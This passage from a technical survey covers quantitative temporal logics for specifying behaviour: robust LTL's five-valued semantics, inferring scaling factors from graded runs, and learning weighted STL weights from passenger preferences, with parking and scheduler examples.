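Olivieri and colleagues then create additional training data in two ways:

- *Counterfactual experience* reuses a movement with a different automaton state. If the car drives to the goal without having passed the checkpoint, the algorithm also calculates what the same drive would have earned if the car had passed it.
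- *Hindsight experience replay* changes the goal. If the car ends up in the wrong place, the algorithm also stores the run as a success at reaching that place.

They compared these methods on four parking tasks, with 20 training runs for each. Counterfactual experience helped most when the task had several stages, and hindsight helped most when the goal was hard to find. In the hardest task, the car had to pass two checkpoints in either order and then park in a particular spot, facing the right way. Only agents trained with both methods learned to do this. With a simulated robot arm, no method was clearly best, but agents trained with both learned faster on two of the three tasks.

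The reward now agrees with the formula exactly, but the formula may still be too generous. The condition for being parked in the right spot is

|x − 0.18| + 0.2·|y − 0.14| + 0.02·|sin θ| + 0.02·|cos θ − 1| < 0.0144,

where θ is the angle between the car and the correct direction. The weights on the angle are so small that a car in exactly the right place can be turned by 33 degrees and still earn the full reward.

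## Where the grades come from: the formula, examples or stated preferences

The parking formula accepts a car turned by 33 degrees because somebody chose weights of 0.02 for the angle. LTL[F] and discounted LTL also need numbers from the designer, and neither logic offers a way to check whether those numbers are good. *Being correct is not enough* (Anevlavis, Philippe and colleagues, 2021) objects that it isn't always clear which quantitative measure leads to the behaviour the designer wants. A designer who doesn't want to pick numbers by hand can derive the grades from the formula, infer them from example runs, or learn them from people's choices.

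### Five values for "always"

Tabuada and Neider (2015), in *Robust Linear Temporal Logic*, derive the grades from the formula. Their formulas look like those of LTL, apart from dots on the temporal operators, and the designer supplies no numbers. "Always p" can be true in only one way, but it can be false in several, and robust LTL ranks these:

| How often p holds | G p | F G p | G F p | F p | Value |
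|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| always | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1111 |
| from some point on, but not always | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0111 |
| infinitely often, but it also fails infinitely often | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0011 |
| at least once, but only finitely often | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0001 |
| never | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0000 |

The middle columns show the truth values of four ordinary LTL formulas. Each formula implies the next, so only five combinations of digits can occur. Only 1111 counts as true, and the other four are degrees of falsehood.

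Tabuada and Neider stop at five values because they want to stay within what LTL can express. Formulas built from G and F alone can distinguish a run without failures from a run with some, and finitely many failures from infinitely many, but not one failure from a thousand. If we also ignore the order of the steps, only the five kinds of run in the table remain.

In robust LTL, F p ("eventually p") has only two values because it can fail in only one way, so a grant after a thousand steps scores the same as an immediate one. Anevlavis and colleagues mention later work that adds prompt eventualities, which bound the wait, to robust LTL without increasing its complexity.

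### When an assumption fails

The five values are mainly useful for specifications of the form "if the environment behaves like this, then the system does that". In LTL, a single failure of an "always" assumption makes the implication true, so the system may then do anything. In robust LTL, the implication has the value 1111 if the guarantee's value is at least as high as the assumption's. Otherwise it has the guarantee's value.

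Suppose a scheduler's designer assumes that two clients never make a request at the same step (a clash), and guarantees that no client ever waits:

| Clashes | Waiting | Assumption | Guarantee | LTL | Robust LTL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| never | never | 1111 | 1111 | true | 1111 |
| once | for ten steps | 0111 | 0111 | true | 1111 |
| once | on and off, forever | 0111 | 0011 | true | 0011 |
| on and off, forever | on and off, forever | 0011 | 0011 | true | 1111 |
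| never | for ten steps | 1111 | 0111 | false | 0111 |

In the third row, LTL accepts a scheduler that never recovers from one clash, but robust LTL doesn't. A value below 1111 is also informative. In the last row, it means that the guarantee fails, but only for a limited time.

This works because robust LTL no longer defines "implies" as "not the assumption, or the guarantee". Its "not" turns 1111 into 0000 and every other value into 1111, because all values below 1111 count as false. Under the old definition, "not the assumption" would be 1111 in the third row, and the scheduler would again get the top grade.

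The comparison is coarse, though. One clash is enough to keep the second row at 1111 for any finite wait, whether the client waits ten steps or a million. Anevlavis and colleagues describe an earlier measure by Bloem and others that limits the ratio of guarantee failures to assumption failures. That measure would distinguish these two waits, but the designer has to supply functions that count the failures.

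For G(request → F grant), the four digits stand for these conditions:

1. Every request eventually gets a grant.
2. If requests come infinitely often, so do grants.
3. If there is a request at every step from some point on, grants come infinitely often.
4. If there is a request at every step, there is at least one grant.

Conditions 2 and 3 are known as strong and weak fairness, and Tabuada and Neider take their appearance here as a sign that the semantics is natural. However, it is an odd way to grade schedulers. If the formula is false, some request gets no grant then or later, so the grants have stopped for good and the value depends almost entirely on the clients. It is 0111 if the requests stop as well, 0011 if they continue with gaps, and 0001 or 0000 if they eventually come at every step. Given the same requests, a scheduler that shuts down after one grant gets the same value as one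 that shuts down after a million.

Robust LTL is also poorly suited to the finite runs of planners and learning agents. On a finite run, F G p and G F p both reduce to whether p holds at the last step, so a single failure would give 0111 if it came in the middle and 0001 if it came at the end.

### The cost of checking five values

Robust LTL has five truth values instead of LTL's two, which raises the bound on the automaton for a formula with k subformulas from about 2^k states to about 5^k. Anevlavis and colleagues lower the bound to 3^k for a large fragment of robust LTL that restricts the left-hand sides of nested implications. For ten subformulas, the bounds are about 1,000 states for LTL, 9.8 million for robust LTL and 59,000 for the fragment.

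The improvement comes from checking the digits separately. Each digit is the truth value of an LTL formula, so the algorithm starts with the last digit, the easiest to satisfy, and stops at the first 0, after at most four LTL checks. The base is 3 because an automaton for F G p needs at most three times as many states as one for p.

Anevlavis and colleagues built this into a tool on top of existing LTL checkers and report a relatively small overhead. In one case study, the specification for an aircraft's brakes assumes that the power and hydraulic supply never drop, and guarantees that a wheel never brakes by accident. In LTL, one moment without power makes the whole specification true, whatever the brakes do.

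Synthesis takes doubly exponential time, as it does for LTL. According to Anevlavis and colleagues, the early methods treat the environment as an opponent and so produce worse controllers than necessary. Later work adds strategies that exploit the environment's mistakes, and these are no more complex than the usual ones.

*Robust Computation Tree Logic* (Nayak, Neider and colleagues, 2022) extends the five values to branching-time logics, again without raising the complexity class. But an implication between two statements about all runs can get the top value, 1111, despite a failure on one run. Suppose the assumption is that office workers never visit a robot's dock, and the guarantee is that the robot can always return there in one step. On one run the workers behave well and the robot does badly. On another, the workers behave at least as badly as the robot did on the first. Robust CTL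 compares the worst value of the assumption over all runs with that of the guarantee, so the implication gets 1111. The more expressive robust CTL* can compare the two on each run, and then the first run lowers the value.

### The dispute over the minimum

Robust LTL uses the minimum for "and", so violating two assumptions is no worse than the more serious violation alone. Tabuada and Neider defend this choice with a run on which p and q both fail at step 0 and hold ever after. "Always p" and "always q" each have the value 0111, and "always p and always q" should have the same value because it also fails only because of that one step. They point out that any other operation meeting the usual conditions for a many-valued "and" sometimes gives a lower value than either part. They concede that the minimum is the wrong choice for counting violated assumptions. The product or the Łukasiewicz reading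 would work better for that.

They then criticise Almagor, Boker and Kupferman for using the minimum without discussing whether it is the best way to formalise quality. Anevlavis et al. and Nayak et al. repeat the criticism.

The objection to using the minimum is weaker for LTL[F] than for a logic with fixed connectives, because the set F may contain any function on [0,1], so a designer who prefers the product can add it. The choice is fixed only for the temporal operators. Using the minimum for these gives every formula finitely many values, which the decision procedures rely on, and, as Andreoni and colleagues showed, preserves the usual equivalences of LTL.

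Tabuada and Neider's argument depends on values that describe how often something fails, so it doesn't carry over to LTL[F]. A designer may well want to give a vending machine a lower score for having neither tea nor coins than for lacking only one of them.

Robust LTL also grades only failures, whereas Almagor, Boker and Kupferman wanted to grade successes as well. Tabuada and Neider describe a dual version that grades successes. In this version, if the environment does something infinitely often when once would have been enough, the system should do its part infinitely often too. Nayak and colleagues leave open whether one branching-time logic can grade both failures and successes.

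The five values can't express that tea matters more than coins. The Boolean formula doesn't contain that information, so a person has to supply it.

### Inferring weights from graded runs

A designer might say that a grant should ideally come at the next step and last for two steps, but that a one-step grant is acceptable if it comes within two steps. Halder and colleagues note that a formal language removes the ambiguity of such sentences. But "ideally" and "acceptable" only rank the two outcomes, so even a perfect translation can't supply numerical grades.

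Almagor, Avni and Kupferman (2013), in *Automatic Generation of Quality Specifications*, assume that designers find it easier to grade a few runs than to choose weights. The designer writes a formula with scaling operators and leaves some of their factors unknown. In their example, with grants in place of acknowledgements, the formula is

G(request → ((X grant ∧ XX grant) ∨ ▽3/4(▽x X grant ∨ ▽y XX grant))).

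The designer has decided that a one-step grant scores at most 3/4, but doesn't know how much to deduct for a delay. Each example is a run that eventually repeats a loop forever, together with a desired score or a range:

| Run, repeated forever | Desired score | Score from the formula | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| request, grant | 3/4 | 3/4 · x | x = 1 |
| request, nothing, grant | 1/3 to 1/2 | 3/4 · y | y between 4/9 and 2/3 |

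Almagor and colleagues suggest x = 1 and y = 1/2. Every other y in the range fits the grades equally well, but the choice could matter when the designer combines this formula with another.

For one run, the algorithm works backwards from the desired score. If the second run should score 3/8, the part after ▽3/4 must have the value 1/2. Since XX grant can only be 0 or 1, the only candidate for y is 1/2. In larger formulas, the part after an unknown factor may have several possible values, but their number grows only linearly with the size of the formula, so the list of candidates stays short. Almagor and colleagues prove that if any factors give the desired score, some combination of candidates does. Raising a factor also moves the score in only one direction, so the algorithm can use binary search.

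Finding unknown factors that give the graded runs their desired scores takes polynomial time if there is only one run and each unknown appears only once in the formula. If either condition fails, the problem is NP-hard, so there is probably no efficient algorithm. The proof encodes Boolean puzzles as graded runs. Each yes-or-no variable gets two unknown factors, one for "yes" and one for "no". A run with desired score 0 forces at least one of them to be 0, and a run with desired score 1 ensures that every clause of the puzzle contains a factor of 1.

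If an unknown factor appears more than once in a formula, its value may have no finite decimal or binary form. For example, if p always holds and ▽x ▽x p should score 1/2, then x must be 1/√2.

As a shortcut for several runs, Almagor and colleagues solve each run separately and then take the smallest, largest or average value of each factor. The resulting scores can be far from the desired ones. For example, suppose that under ▽x p ∨ ▽y q, a run with only p and a run with only q should both score 1. Solving them separately may give (x, y) = (1, 0) and (0, 1). Taking the smallest values then gives both runs a score of 0, and averaging gives both 1/2. Taking the largest values gives the correct scores here but fails for the negated formula.

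They tested the shortcut on five formulas. In the table, a match is a run that gets its desired score, and the error is the average distance from the desired scores for the best of the three combinations:

| Formula | Graded runs | Unknown factors | Matches, shortcut | Matches, exhaustive search | Error, shortcut | Error, random factors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 0.03 | 0.23 |
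| 2 | 6 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 0.17 | 0.32 |
| 3 | 8 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 4 | 5 | 2 | 2 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| 5 | 11 | 8 | 2 | 6 | 0.10 | 0.35 |

The shortcut took between 10 and 37 seconds, compared with up to 620 for the exhaustive search. Almagor and colleagues say that the shortcut performs very well compared to the optimum, but this overstates its result on formula 5. Even the exhaustive search matched more than half of the grades for only two of the five formulas, so no choice of factors could have satisfied the designer for the other three.

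Almagor and colleagues also inferred factors from some of the runs and tested them on the rest, with mixed results. For formula 2, the error on the remaining runs was 0.47, worse than the 0.32 that random factors gave on the full set. They consider this test sometimes unreliable, because a designer picks the runs by hand and the two groups may have little in common.

The method fills in factors but doesn't correct the formula around them. Formula 5, which describes the traffic lights at a junction, contains a safety rule and two efficiency rules. The first efficiency rule limits the score to 0.4 if the lights are ever red in all directions, and the second limits it to 0.9 if this keeps happening forever. Joining the rules with "and" gives the lower limit, so the score is 0.4 whether the lights are all red once or again and again. The second rule therefore makes no difference, whatever factors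 the algorithm finds for the four directions. Swapping the two limits would give 0.9 when it happens once and 0.4 when it keeps happening, which is presumably what the designers wanted.

### Learning weights from choices

A passenger may find it hard to give a drive a score between 0 and 1, but can usually say which of two drives was better. *A Safe Preference Learning Approach for Personalization with Applications to Autonomous Vehicles* (Karagulle, Aréchiga and colleagues, 2023) uses such comparisons to learn the weights in weighted STL, a version of signal temporal logic in which weights on parts of a formula affect the score. The method takes the traffic rules and their order of priority as given, and looks for weights that give the preferred drive in each pair the higher score.

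The simplest way to add weights is to multiply each margin by a positive number before taking the minimum. Suppose a car must stop before a line and wait there for a minimum time:

| Drive | Distance before the line (m) | Extra waiting time (s) | Score, equal weights | Score, weight 2 on time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| B | 0.8 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| C | −0.3 | 3 | −0.3 | −0.3 |

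With equal weights, drive B ranks above drive A. If the passenger prefers A, giving time any weight above 1.6 puts A first. Drive C crosses the line, and its score stays negative under any positive weights because they don't change the sign of a margin. Learning the weights can therefore reorder the lawful drives but can't rank an unlawful one above them.

This protection reduces accuracy. If a passenger prefers C to A, no positive weights can reproduce that choice. The weighted score also no longer measures how large a disturbance the drive could tolerate.

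Karagulle and colleagues tested their method in a pilot study with human subjects, using a simulated stop sign and pedestrian crossing. They report that it captured preferences about as well as existing methods, and did notably better when safety was considered. The learned weights give an ordinary weighted STL formula, which a designer can use to synthesise a controller that obeys the rules and suits the passenger. *Safe and Optimal Learning from Preferences via Weighted Temporal Logic* (2025) applies preference learning with weighted temporal logic to robotics and Formula 1.

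Two simulated scenarios don't show whether the weights would suit the same passenger elsewhere. Halder and colleagues warn that weights depend heavily on the scenario and are easy to misread. In the three drives, for example, raising the weight on waiting time favoured A, the drive with the *shorter* wait, because a larger weight makes a small positive margin less likely to be the minimum. For negative margins, a larger weight has the opposite effect and makes a violation count for more.

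Halder and colleagues also cite user studies that cast doubt on how well people can interpret STL specifications. They respond that in engineering practice, experts write the formulas or derive them from data. A passenger who compares drives does not have to read a formula, but somebody still has to write the rules whose weights the passenger's answers determine. Halder and colleagues prefer a strict order of priority because it needs no weights between rules. Their planner still depends on numbers they chose, such as the weight on how long a violation lasts.
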